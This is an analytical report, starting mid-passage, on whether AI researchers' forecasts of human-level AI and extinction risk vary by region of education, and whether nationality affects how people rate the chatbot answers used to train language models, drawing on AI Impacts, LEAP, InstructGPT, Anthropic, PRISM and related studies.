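A chooses the tool, while B and C choose the companion. All three value both control and connection, but B ranks them differently from A. C has the same priorities as A but believes the companion is easier to control. If C learned that this was wrong, C would switch to the tool, but B would not. A survey that recorded only the choice would not distinguish B from C, and neither would a company that recorded only which of two chatbot answers a rater preferred.

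Most of the differences in the Moral Machine look like the one between A and B. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) found something similar in 70,000 responses about when it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save several. The pattern of preferences was the same in every country, but its strength varied considerably.

Other differences may come from applying a shared value in different conditions. In the Moral Machine, players in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more forgiving of pedestrians who crossed illegally. Awad and colleagues suggest this may be because these players were used to people breaking such rules without punishment. They may respect the law as much as Germans do but consider crossing on a red light a minor offence.

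Anthropic's categories can also separate Claude users with similar wishes, such as two who were trying to care for their parents. One, a Korean, wanted financial independence to pay for their parents' retirement. The other, an American health worker who was looking after dying parents while doing a demanding job, wanted AI to take over some of the work of organising life.

The best candidate for a real difference in values is whether AI should have feelings. In Ge and colleagues' study, 82% of Chinese participants wanted AI to have feelings, and 76% of European Americans did not. But some participants may have imagined a machine with feelings as kind, and others as unpredictable. If so, they might all want a kind and predictable machine and disagree only about how to get one. Ge and colleagues did not ask people to explain their choices, so we can't tell from their results how many disagreed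 about the aim itself.

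## Do experts' forecasts depend on where the experts come from?

Machine-learning researchers who took their first degree in Asia tend to expect human-level AI sooner than those who took it elsewhere. The gap was very large in a 2016 survey and has been smaller since, and its cause is still unclear. The gap matters because governments and journalists often quote a single figure for expert opinion, which can shift by decades depending on who was asked. Even a panel with a perfect mix of nationalities could be badly wrong, since every group on it can make the same mistake.

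### Thirty years or seventy-four

For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They invited 1,634 people in the spring of 2016, and 21% replied. They asked most respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

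The combined answers gave an even chance of this within 45 years. The figure was 30 years for respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia and 74 for those who had been undergraduates in North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, China (28 years) and the United States (76 years).

These labels describe where respondents were educated, not their nationality or residence. A researcher with a degree from Beijing and a job in California counted as Asian, and many of the Asian respondents were studying or working outside Asia.

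The groups were also fairly small. Grace and colleagues report 352 respondents in one place and 406 in their demographics table, where 31% had been undergraduates in Asia, 27% in Europe, 25% in North America and 7% in the Middle East. The Asian figure therefore comes from at most about 125 people and the North American figure from at most about 100. The actual numbers are probably lower, because some respondents got a different question.

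Even so, the regional difference is unlikely to be due to chance. When Grace and colleagues controlled for gender, seniority, citations and the version of the question, North American forecasts were still roughly 2.9 times as long as Asian ones, and European forecasts 1.7 times as long.

The researchers disagreed much less about some specific jobs. The table shows how many years from 2016 each group thought it would take before there was a 50% chance that machines could do the job better and more cheaply than people.

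| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10.2 | 13.2 | 10.6 |
| Retail salesperson | 10.0 | 18.8 | 20.2 |
| Surgeon | 31.4 | 46.4 | 41.0 |
| AI researcher | 109.0 | 80.0 | 123.6 |
| All occupations | 104.2 | 130.8 | 168.6 |

Asian-educated researchers did not expect everything sooner. Europeans expected the automation of AI research well before either Asians or North Americans did, and the Asian and North American forecasts for truck drivers were only about five months apart. The size of the regional gap also evidently depends on how the question is worded. The last row describes almost the same event as high-level machine intelligence, but its North American figure is 1.6 times the Asian one, compared with 2.5 times for high-level machine intelligence.

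### The gap in later surveys

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues asked a similar question of researchers who had published at the same two conferences, and they analysed 296 forecasts in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They used a less demanding definition, under which machines had to outperform the typical paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Researchers educated in Asia again gave earlier dates than those educated in North America.

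Zhang and colleagues describe the Asian forecasts as 49% shorter, but they appear to have read a coefficient on a logarithmic scale as a percentage. Converting the coefficient to a percentage gives a difference of just under 40%. The same conversion gives 65% for the 2016 survey.

The 2019 result is also much less certain. Zhang and colleagues tested many possible influences at once, and with that many tests some will look significant by chance. They ask anyone who cites the finding to mention that it would not be statistically significant after correcting for this. On its own it is weak evidence, but it points in the same direction as the stronger 2016 result.

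AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has since repeated the 2016 survey several times. Its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) had 738 respondents and an overall forecast of 37 years, but it gives no results by region.

In a 2023 survey, experts' forecasts differed by where they were educated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the responses of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading conferences and journals. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047. Respondents educated in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than the others did as a group. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, there was another survey in 2024, with results to follow.

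The earlier gap of 44 years and the later gap of 11 aren't directly comparable. The first is between Asia and North America alone, while the second is between Asia and all other regions, including Europe, whose forecasts fell between those of Asia and North America in 2016. Forecasts had also become shorter overall, leaving less room for a gap measured in years. A difference of 11 years is still large when the typical answer is 24 years.

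Views changed more over time than they differed between regions. The combined forecast moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. In 2016 the Asian-educated group had given an even chance by 2046, and by 2023 researchers as a whole gave almost the same date. This makes the group's 2016 forecast look less unusual, though it doesn't show that the forecast was right.

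### Forecasts of catastrophe

Researchers educated in Asia also gave somewhat higher estimates of extinction risk. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked for the probability that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% among people educated in Asia and 5% among those educated in North America or Europe.

The two groups' views may have been much closer than medians of 10% and 5% suggest. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few people change their answers. Across the whole sample, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, depending on the wording. If 51% of one group and 45% of the other did so, their medians could easily be 10% and 5%.

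In another question, all respondents were asked to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The median answers hardly differed by region at the catastrophic end. The medians do not add up to 100% because each was calculated separately.

| Long-run effect on humanity | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 15% | 10% | 10% |
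| On balance good | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Extremely bad, such as extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |

Asian-educated researchers were more hopeful on the whole, as the East Asian public tends to be, but no less worried about the worst case. A forecaster who expects AI to become very powerful soon could reasonably hold both views.

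People's extinction estimates varied nearly as much with how much they had thought about the question as with their region. The median was 9% among those who had thought about it a lot and 5% among those who had thought about it little. Part of the regional difference could therefore come from one regional group having thought about the question more, but Grace and colleagues do not report results by both factors together.

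### Possible causes

Uneven response rates don't explain much. In 2016, people educated in Asia made up 31% of respondents and 34% of a random sample of those who had not replied. In 2023, according to AI Impacts, people educated in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as researchers in general. The survey offered $50, but respondents in some countries could only give the money to charity, which may have contributed to the lower response rate.

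The effect on the combined forecast is small. If 40% of the people invited had been educated in Asia, they would make up about 34% of the replies. Restoring the missing 6 percentage points would bring the forecast forward by roughly 0.06 × 11 years, or eight months. This calculation can't show whether the Asian-educated researchers who replied think like those who didn't.

Seniority doesn't explain the differences well either. Neither experience nor citations clearly predicted when respondents to the 2016 and 2023 surveys expected high-level machine intelligence. They also made little difference to views of risk. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, compared with 56% of those with more than 10,000 citations and 48% of those with 20 or more years in their field.

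Differences between fields also seem too small to explain the 44-year gap between regions. Grace and colleagues compared their 2016 results with a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, who had asked almost the same question. The median date was 2065 among Walsh's robotics experts, 2061 among his other AI experts, and 2057 among the machine-learning researchers in the 2016 survey. These medians span only eight years, though people from different regions may specialise in different parts of machine learning, which this comparison doesn't separate.

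A more promising explanation is that people read the question differently. Only some may think of plumbing and nursing when they read "every task", and those who do will probably give a later date. This would help explain why Asian and North American researchers nearly agreed about truck drivers, whose work is easy to picture, but not why they disagreed by a factor of two about shop assistants, whose work is also familiar.

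Wording has large effects on these forecasts. In 2023, Grace and colleagues randomly chose half of the respondents to name the years by which the chance of high-level machine intelligence would reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance of it arriving within 10, 20 and 40 years. The questions are logically equivalent, but the first group's answers implied an even chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. The combined forecast was 2047 when the survey asked about automating all tasks and 2116 when it asked about automating all occupations. Because the versions were assigned at random, they should not have caused the regional gap, but people could easily understand questions this sensitive to wording in different ways.

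Education and origin are also hard to separate. Researchers infer where people come from by where they earned their first degree, and Zhang and colleagues warn that this can put up to 20% of people in the wrong region. Such errors would shrink any measured difference due to origin. If a fifth of the people in each of two groups belonged in the other, the measured gap would be 60% of the true one (0.8 − 0.2). But if forecasts differ because of what universities teach, or what people hear from their teachers and classmates, the place of the degree is the right thing to measure.

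"Asia" is also a very broad category. It groups Japanese, Indian and Chinese researchers, although public views of AI differ greatly among those countries.

People from different cultures may also differ in how they state probabilities. The psychologist J. Frank Yates and colleagues asked people in several countries general-knowledge questions and how sure they were of each answer. Chinese respondents tended to overestimate their accuracy by more than Americans did. Japanese respondents did not show this tendency, so it does not hold across Asia.

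Overconfidence would not necessarily produce earlier dates. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 60% chance of human-level AI within 40 years but writes 80%, while another thinks the chance is 40% but writes 20%. Both have exaggerated, which makes the first seem to expect AI sooner and the second later. When a survey instead asks for the years by which the chance reaches 10%, 50% and 90%, overconfidence should mainly bring the 10% and 90% years closer together and may leave the 50% year unchanged.

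Overconfidence explains the extinction estimates even less well. Someone who is overconfident that a catastrophe will not happen should estimate a 5% risk as closer to zero, but the Asian-educated researchers gave higher figures than the others. AI researchers also have more practice with probability than most people, and may not share the habits of students answering quiz questions.

Comparing the regional gap between the two versions of the question would be a useful test. If the gap appeared only when people had to state probabilities, regional differences in how people usually state them would be a likely cause. Grace and colleagues adjusted for the version of the question in their 2016 analysis, but they assumed that the version affected every region equally.

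### Who sits on today's panels

Many recent forecasts come from standing panels, which researchers can survey again as AI changes. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one of the best known, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the experts who answered one round were 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. The round also included 58 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting events in general) and 1,022 members of the public.

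Think-tank staff were the largest group of experts, and computer scientists and people from industry together made up only 43%. Even without considering nationality, this population is very different from the conference authors in the AI Impacts surveys.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) divides panelists into experts, superforecasters and the public but does not report their nationalities, so readers can't tell whether the panel has a regional skew or whether panelists from different regions disagree. One question was about AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years, but readers can't infer from this how many panelists are American.

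The panel's main question was about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The institute defined it as a commercially available system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. These dates aren't directly comparable with those from the AI Impacts surveys, which included physical tasks.

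The correct answer to this question depends on who is on the panel, because the event being forecast is agreement among the panelists. If the institute recruited many panelists from a country where experts set a high bar for calling something AGI, the correct answer would be a later year, even if the technology developed in the same way.

Such questions are also easy to misreport. After critics complained about the report presented in *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute reworded one of its results. The result was that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI was closest to a scenario of rapid progress. This is a forecast of panelists' opinions, not the probability that the average expert gave to rapid progress.

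A global survey of AI researchers published in 2025 by O'Donovan and colleagues was larger than any of these. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey, says it had 53% more respondents than its own 2023 survey, or about 4,250. But AI Impacts also says that only 4% of those invited replied, compared with 15% for its own survey, and that O'Donovan and colleagues did not make clear how they chose whom to invite. With so few replies, a sample can include many countries and still give a poor picture of opinion in each. AI Impacts does not say in its comparison where the respondents came from.

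The 28-year figure for China from 2016 describes people who were educated there, an unknown number of whom had left. A survey of researchers working in China would be more informative if it also recorded where they had studied. If Chinese graduates in both Shanghai and San Francisco gave early dates, that would suggest that education or upbringing was the cause. If only those in Shanghai did, their current surroundings would be a more likely cause.

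### How the mix changes a forecast

The 2016 medians can show how much the make-up of a panel might matter. Suppose that one group gives human-level AI an even chance of arriving within 30 years and another within 74, and that each group thinks the chance is the same every year until it arrives. This is called an exponential forecast. If *m* is a group's median, then:

chance within *t* years = 1 − 2^(−*t* / *m*)

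The chance within 50 years is 1 − 2^(−50/30), or about 69%, by the first group's forecast, and 1 − 2^(−50/74), or about 37%, by the second group's. A mixed panel's forecast is the average of the two, weighted by each group's share of the panel.

| Share of panel with the 30-year median | Share with the 74-year median | Chance within 50 years | Panel's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 44% | 61 years |
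| 50% | 50% | 53% | 46 years |
| 80% | 20% | 62% | 35 years |

The organisers of the first panel would report that human-level AI probably won't arrive within 50 years, and those of the third would report that it probably will, even if no expert on either panel changed their mind.

The mix matters less when the gap is smaller. If the medians were 18 and 29 years, the same 11-year gap as in 2023, moving from the first mix to the third would raise the chance within 50 years from 73% to 82%, about half the change in the table.

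In the AI Impacts surveys, each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fit a curve to each respondent's answers, then average the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps involve judgment calls. For example, the usual type of curve assumes that human-level AI will certainly arrive eventually, which some respondents may not believe. Two analysts could therefore publish different forecasts from the same answers.

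### Why the right mix isn't enough

If a panel has too many North Americans, its organisers can give the other members more weight. This corrects the skew, but it can't correct a mistake that all the groups make. A panel's error has two parts:

panel's error = shared error + weighted average of each group's own error

Changing the weights affects only the second part. Suppose human-level AI arrives 20 years after the survey. If one group forecast 30 years and another 74, both forecasts are too late, and their simple average, 52 years, is off by 32 years. No weighting of the two groups can bring the panel's average below 30 years. A panel weighted equally between the groups would therefore be much less accurate than one drawn only from the first group.

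Now suppose it arrives after 50 years. The first group's forecast was 20 years too early and the second's was 24 years too late, so their average is two years off, closer than either forecast. Disagreement between regions is useful when the groups' errors cancel out like this, but nobody can know in advance whether they will.

Experts can share large errors about AI, as LEAP's panelists did when they badly underestimated progress in programming. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 33% on a test of hard coding problems by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score on one set of the problems soon after the survey closed.

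Experts can be too optimistic as well. Researchers surveyed in 2016 gave an even chance that AI would beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds by about 2020, but it had not done so when Zhang and colleagues published their results in 2022. By contrast, researchers surveyed in 2019 expected AI to outperform professional testers on all Atari games by 2024, and DeepMind announced a system that did so about six months after they answered. Including people from more countries would have improved any of these forecasts only if those people had predicted more accurately.

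A forecast should be judged by its accuracy, not by how well the panel represents the world. Including researchers in more countries may still improve accuracy if they have different information, such as knowledge of Chinese laboratories that American researchers lack. Organisers can test whether including them helps by recording where forecasters come from and scoring each group's predictions once the outcomes are known.

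It is too early to tell which group's forecast is more accurate. Ten years after the 2016 survey, machines still can't do every task better and more cheaply than people. Under the exponential forecasts above, the chance of this was 79% for the 30-year group and 91% for the 74-year group. The outcome was therefore only about 1.15 times as likely under the second group's forecast, which is hardly any evidence in its favour.

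Short-range predictions can be checked sooner, but the group that makes the most accurate ones may still be wrong about when human-level AI will arrive. Zhang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the dates that researchers gave for particular milestones, such as writing a bestseller or folding laundry, and the dates they gave for human-level AI.

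## Who rates the answers that AI models learn from, and do raters from different countries disagree?

Most of the raters who told OpenAI their nationality in 2022 came from outside the West, while Anthropic's early ratings came mainly from people in the United States. This evidence doesn't show that raters are mostly Western, and outsiders know much less about today's raters. Nationality may also affect ratings less than critics assume, because developers tell raters what to reward and often keep those whose judgments match their own. When researchers put the same everyday requests to people in five countries, most of the disagreement was between people from the same country. Nationality may matter more when an answer has to fit a particular culture, but the evidence for that comes from smaller studies.

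### Two early groups of raters

The best-known case is OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing website, and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers. In a voluntary survey that 19 of them answered, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Seven other nationalities, including Canadian, Indian and Zimbabwean, had about 5% each. These percentages fit 18 answers, four of them from Westerners (three Americans and a Canadian).

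This is too few people to show that the whole group was mostly non-Western. The other 22 or so contractors gave no nationality, so the Western share could be anywhere from 10% to 65%. Ouyang and colleagues describe the group as mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. In the original survey, 53% gave their ethnicity as Southeast Asian, which doesn't tell us where they lived. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a review of how AI developers choose values and training data, reports this figure as the share of contractors based in Southeast Asia.

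Filipinos had also worked on an earlier OpenAI project. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes its raters as more likely to be White and American, but lists 30% of them as Filipino.

The complaint applies much better to Anthropic's early raters. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) recruited most of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and accepted only US-based workers there. These workers supplied about 80% of the data. The rest came from people hired on Upwork, and the researchers don't give their countries.

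| | OpenAI's InstructGPT | Anthropic's early assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Hired through | Upwork and Scale AI | Mechanical Turk and Upwork |
| Known origins | 14 of the 18 who gave a nationality were not Western | Workers in the United States supplied about 80% of the data |
| Main grounds for selection | Agreement with researchers, handling of sensitive content | Quality of writing |
| Measured agreement | 73% between raters | 63% between raters and researchers |

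Counting raters by nationality can also mislead, because some raters do far more work than others. At one point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of Anthropic's data. Half the raters in a group could be Filipino even if Americans produced nine-tenths of the ratings. OpenAI's survey of its raters was anonymous, so we can't tell from it how many of the InstructGPT ratings came from each nationality.

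### How raters learn a developer's standard

InstructGPT's raters judged answers partly by OpenAI's written instructions on what counted as helpful, truthful and harmless. OpenAI's researchers answered their questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. One instruction was that a helpful answer should not assume "football" means American football. For borderline cases, raters had to ask themselves which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

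OpenAI also changed the priorities in its instructions during the project. It told raters to put helpfulness to the user first when they were producing training data, but to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater who followed both sets of instructions could prefer a risky but useful answer in the first stage and reject it in the second, even if their own values hadn't changed.

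OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this instruction is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged even on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Someone who knew only the raters' nationalities might have attributed the hedging to their culture instead.

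Screening raters can remove disagreement before the work begins. OpenAI asked candidates for rating work to flag sensitive text, rank answers and write replies to sensitive requests. Its researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own, using a rough cutoff of 75% agreement, and scored the replies. They also asked candidates which cultural groups they could recognise sensitive speech about, so that the team could cover many groups.

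How much cultural disagreement a screening test removes depends on its questions. Suppose a candidate agrees with the researchers on 90% of ordinary comparisons but on only 40% of those where cultures differ. If culturally disputed comparisons make up a tenth of the test, she scores 85% (0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 40) and passes. If they make up half, she scores 65% and fails. A test that concentrates on sensitive content is therefore more likely to reject people who see such content differently from the developer.

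Raters still have a financial reason to conform after they are hired. Bai and colleagues describe a common quality check in which researchers label a small set of "golden" examples themselves, mix them into the work and check raters' labels against their own. This gives raters an incentive to match the researchers' labels, and newcomers an incentive to match experienced colleagues. According to *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of human-feedback training, developers use agreement with experts to decide which raters to keep. A rater in Manila who prefers blunt answers but knows that the client likes gentle ones will probably choose the gentle answer, which then enters the data as her preference.

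Screening and payment may not account for all the agreement among InstructGPT's raters. OpenAI hired a second group from the same suppliers without screening them or using their work in training. This group preferred InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 about as often as the first group did, and its members agreed with each other slightly more often, 77% of the time compared with 73%. In another test, the researchers divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the choices of the group left out with 70% accuracy, compared with 72% for the groups they were trained on.

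Many of the comparisons were probably easy, since customers mostly wanted help with tasks such as writing and brainstorming. The second test didn't group raters by nationality either. Training a reward model on the Filipino raters' judgments and testing it on the Americans' would have been more informative, though there may have been too few raters to do this.

Anthropic relied less on agreement. Bai and colleagues largely let workers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and checked the quality of their writing instead of their choices. Workers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. But the choice of workers still favoured one country. The researchers had tried international workers and found their data "considerably lower" in quality, though they based this on spot checks, not a systematic study. People who write sophisticated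 English are easier to find in some countries than others, so a writing test can narrow the range of nationalities even if it ignores opinions.

Customers' preferences also matter, along with those of developers and raters. Most of InstructGPT's training requests came from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, the company admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. More than 96% of the data was in English. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that they aligned the model to their own preferences as well as their raters', and that OpenAI's customers did not represent everyone whom AI would affect.

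### From raters to authors

Developers have published little about their raters since then. *Decoding Alignment* found no further information on how OpenAI hired, selected or prepared raters for GPT-4 and later work. To test whether a current model's raters are mostly Western, an outsider would need to know where they come from and what share of the judgments each group makes. The raters' instructions and screening tests would also matter, as would how much of the training uses no human ratings.

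*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), a research project, gives the fullest recent account of a rater pool. The researchers, most of them at Meta, used a data-labelling platform to recruit 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They paid between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on education and country. Raters received training and took attention tests, and other people checked their written explanations. The project shows that a large company can recruit widely and report how it did so, but it doesn't show whom Meta or its competitors hire to train their products.

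All these projects used outside suppliers, which makes it harder to trace where raters come from. The need for specialists adds to the difficulty, because a developer that wants a doctor or a programmer to check an answer may care more about qualifications than country. Nationality should matter little when a chemist checks a calculation, but it could matter more when a doctor judges whether an AI should tell a patient bluntly that treatment is unlikely to work, because medical customs differ between countries.

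Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) note in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that the cost of human feedback encourages developers to replace new human ratings with preferences collected from websites such as Reddit, or with language models that simulate people. In the second case, an AI judge chooses between answers in place of a human rater.

If the judge follows written rules, much of the influence moves from the raters to the people who write the rules. InstructGPT's 40 raters ranked answers to about 33,000 requests, or roughly 800 each, so each person's taste could affect only a small part of the data. A single written rule can affect every comparison in which the judge applies it. Anthropic uses its January 2026 constitution to rank responses, so the people who wrote it can have this broader influence.

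Human raters still have some influence when an AI model judges answers against written rules. A rule that tells an AI to be respectful doesn't settle whether it may contradict an elderly user, so the judge has to interpret the word based on the text and human feedback it learned from. People in any country can read a published rulebook and object to a particular sentence, which they can't do with the judgments of a secret group of raters. But they can't tell from the rulebook alone how closely the finished model follows it, or how much of the model's behaviour comes from human ratings.

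### Within countries and between them

If raters from different countries agreed about everything, it would hardly matter who they were. The difficulty in testing this is that people in the same country disagree too. Suppose that raters choose between a frank answer and a cautious one. Then:

extra disagreement due to country = (share preferring the frank answer in A − share preferring it in B)²

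The extra disagreement is how much more often two raters disagree when they come from different countries than when they come from the same one. In each of these invented examples, the majority of raters in one country gives the opposite answer to the majority in the other.

| Prefer the frank answer in A | Prefer it in B | Two raters from the same country disagree | Two raters from different countries disagree |
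|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 45% | 49.5% | 50.5% |
| 60% | 40% | 48% | 52% |
| 80% | 20% | 32% | 68% |

In the second row, most people in A want frankness and most people in B want caution, so a model trained only on raters from A could answer differently from one trained only on raters from B. A developer who looked at pairs of raters might still conclude that nationality was unimportant, because a rater from A will disagree with a rater from B only slightly more often than with another rater from A.

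Zhang and colleagues carried out the largest direct test. Besides collecting training data, they had YouGov survey 15,000 people in the same five countries, with samples that matched each population by age, gender, education and region. The researchers wrote 60 everyday requests, such as for travel tips or help with writing. Each person saw 20 of them in a local language and chose among four answers to each. Three were hand-picked to express one value, its opposite and a balance between the two, and the fourth was the usual answer from one of Meta's Llama models.

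Most of the requests involved two contrasts, one between traditional or religious values and secular, rational ones, and the other between valuing economic and physical security and valuing self-expression. Political scientists had identified these as the main ways values vary in the World Values Survey, which covers many countries. One might therefore expect people in India and France to choose quite different answers.

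Scores on the two contrasts did not differ significantly between the five countries, at least for everyday requests, but people within each country varied widely. Most scores in every country were near the middle, though a substantial share of people fell into each of the four combinations of values. With an average of 3,000 people per country, the survey would probably have detected a large national difference.

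Chance inflates the variation between individuals somewhat. About 14 of each person's 20 requests involved the two contrasts, so if these were evenly divided, each score came from about seven choices. People with no preference would often score well above or below the middle by chance. This noise mostly cancels out across thousands of people, so it would not hide a large gap between national averages.

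The result applies only to the questions and countries in the survey. None of the five countries is in Africa or East Asia, and a request for travel tips gives people little reason to think about God or family duty. People may also hold traditional values without wanting a chatbot to express them. The survey is good evidence that adding Indian or Brazilian raters would barely change a model's answers to ordinary requests on these two dimensions, but it isn't evidence about answers to questions on abortion, blasphemy or how to address one's parents.

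PRISM, a dataset by Kirk and colleagues, records conversations that 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries had with 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person to start six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial in their community or country. Up to four models answered each opening message, and the person scored every answer from 1 to 100.

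The ranking of the models varied by region. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 was four places lower among Americans, a small Llama model was seven places lower in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral was seven places higher in Africa. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the regional samples were modest. At least 600 of the participants belonged to the British and American samples, so the other 33 national samples averaged fewer than 30 people each. Kirk and colleagues found that even samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate the ten best models clearly.

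Participants also wrote their own questions, so people from different regions were not always judging the same thing. Americans, for example, asked about abortion more often than people in any other region did. A model that answers questions about abortion badly will therefore lose more points in the United States, even if everyone would have disliked its answers equally. The researchers reduced this problem by using a balanced set of conversations but could not remove it.

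People who asked nearly identical questions still differed in how they rated the answers. One group of people who asked whether God exists included seven who were religious and seven who were not. A developer who recruited one rater from each of 14 countries might never notice a division between believers and non-believers, because the sample could include too few of either.

Americans also disagreed widely with one another. When the model they chose most often appeared with three others, they chose it only 45% of the time. Participants largely agreed that answers should be factual and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided over whether an AI should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a far wider spread of answers.

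Ordinary preference data can hide disagreement because raters can choose only among the answers they see. Zhang and colleagues imagine two groups of users who tell a chatbot they are struggling with a loss. One group wants comfort that draws on their faith, and the other wants secular advice about giving themselves time to heal. If the model writes four secular answers, the two groups may choose the same one, and the data will show agreement.

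To see how often this might happen, the researchers had 21 models answer their everyday requests. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of a model's four answers leaned towards traditional values or towards security. When they asked one model for four answers representing diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from an average of 15% to 60%. PRISM's participants saw answers from several models at once, but the same lack of variety affected its data. A finding that raters in two countries agree is therefore much more convincing when the researchers made sure the answers differed.

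### Offensive and unsafe content

Raters' nationality may affect their judgments about offence and safety more than their judgments about travel tips, because words that are insulting in one country can be harmless in another. Developers also use judgments about offence and safety to decide what a model should refuse to say. Three datasets address different obstacles to comparing these judgments across countries.

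The first obstacle to comparing countries is having too few raters for each item. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons were judged by only one person each, because of cost. If one American and one Indian disagree about a conversation, nobody can tell whether their countries disagree or just the two of them. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, therefore had many people from the United States and India rate the safety of each chatbot conversation, and recorded how the votes divided between groups instead of a single verdict. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between the two countries on a single conversation, such as 40% against 60%, a study would need nearly 100 raters from each. Averaging over many conversations would require fewer raters, but would reveal less about which conversations divided the countries.

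*D3CODE* (2024) covers more of the world. Its 4,309 participants, from 21 countries in eight regions, judged how offensive social media comments were. Each region had between 516 and 554 participants, so no region dominates the results as the United States and Britain do in PRISM. But the regional samples differed in age and gender. In sub-Saharan Africa, 60% of participants were aged 18 to 30, compared with 31% in Oceania. Men made up 58% of the African sample and 40% of the North American one. If young men are harder to offend than older women, Africans could appear more tolerant than North Americans even if people of the same age and gender answered alike everywhere. Comparisons between regions therefore have to account for these differences.

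*Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) presents CREHate, a set of 1,580 English-language posts that people from Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States separately labelled for hate speech. The researchers took 980 posts from an existing collection and gathered the other 600 from the first four countries. Because all the posts are in English, a bad translation can't be the reason Singaporeans and Americans disagree about one. They may disagree because an American doesn't recognise a Singaporean slur, which a developer could correct by explaining the word. An explanation would not help if both groups understood the post but differed over how much abuse people should tolerate.

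CREHate's main labels also hide disagreement within countries. Each post has one label per country, so a country where 51% of raters see hate speech gets the same label as one where 99% do. Two countries with opposite labels may differ by only a few votes.

### Answers that have to fit a culture

Newer studies test whether people prefer answers that suit their own culture. *PLURAL* (2026) compared a model adapted to different countries' values with an unmodified one. Participants in India, Brazil and Japan saw pairs of answers without knowing which model wrote which. The adapted model had a 72% chance of being preferred in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil. One participant called its answers "quintessentially Indian".

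The Brazilian result was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that Brazilians care less about cultural fit than Indians do, because the difference between 58% and 72% could also be due to chance. The researchers wanted to include Malaysia and Zimbabwe too, but the recruitment website Prolific had too few participants there. Developers who want a more international group of raters would have the same trouble if they relied on this kind of website.

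A preference for the adapted model could also mean that its answers were better in general. To rule this out, researchers can show people in one country answers that suit another. *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026) did something similar with the morals of stories. People in 14 language groups read summaries of five stories and chose between pairs of morals, giving more than 2,100 judgments. Some morals came from people who shared the reader's language and region, others came from elsewhere, and some had been written for a different story.

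Readers slightly preferred morals from their own culture, even after the researchers accounted for which story a moral belonged to. They much more strongly preferred morals that fitted the story, so a rater from the right country would be little help if the model had misunderstood it. Readers also tended to prefer morals written by AI to those written by people.

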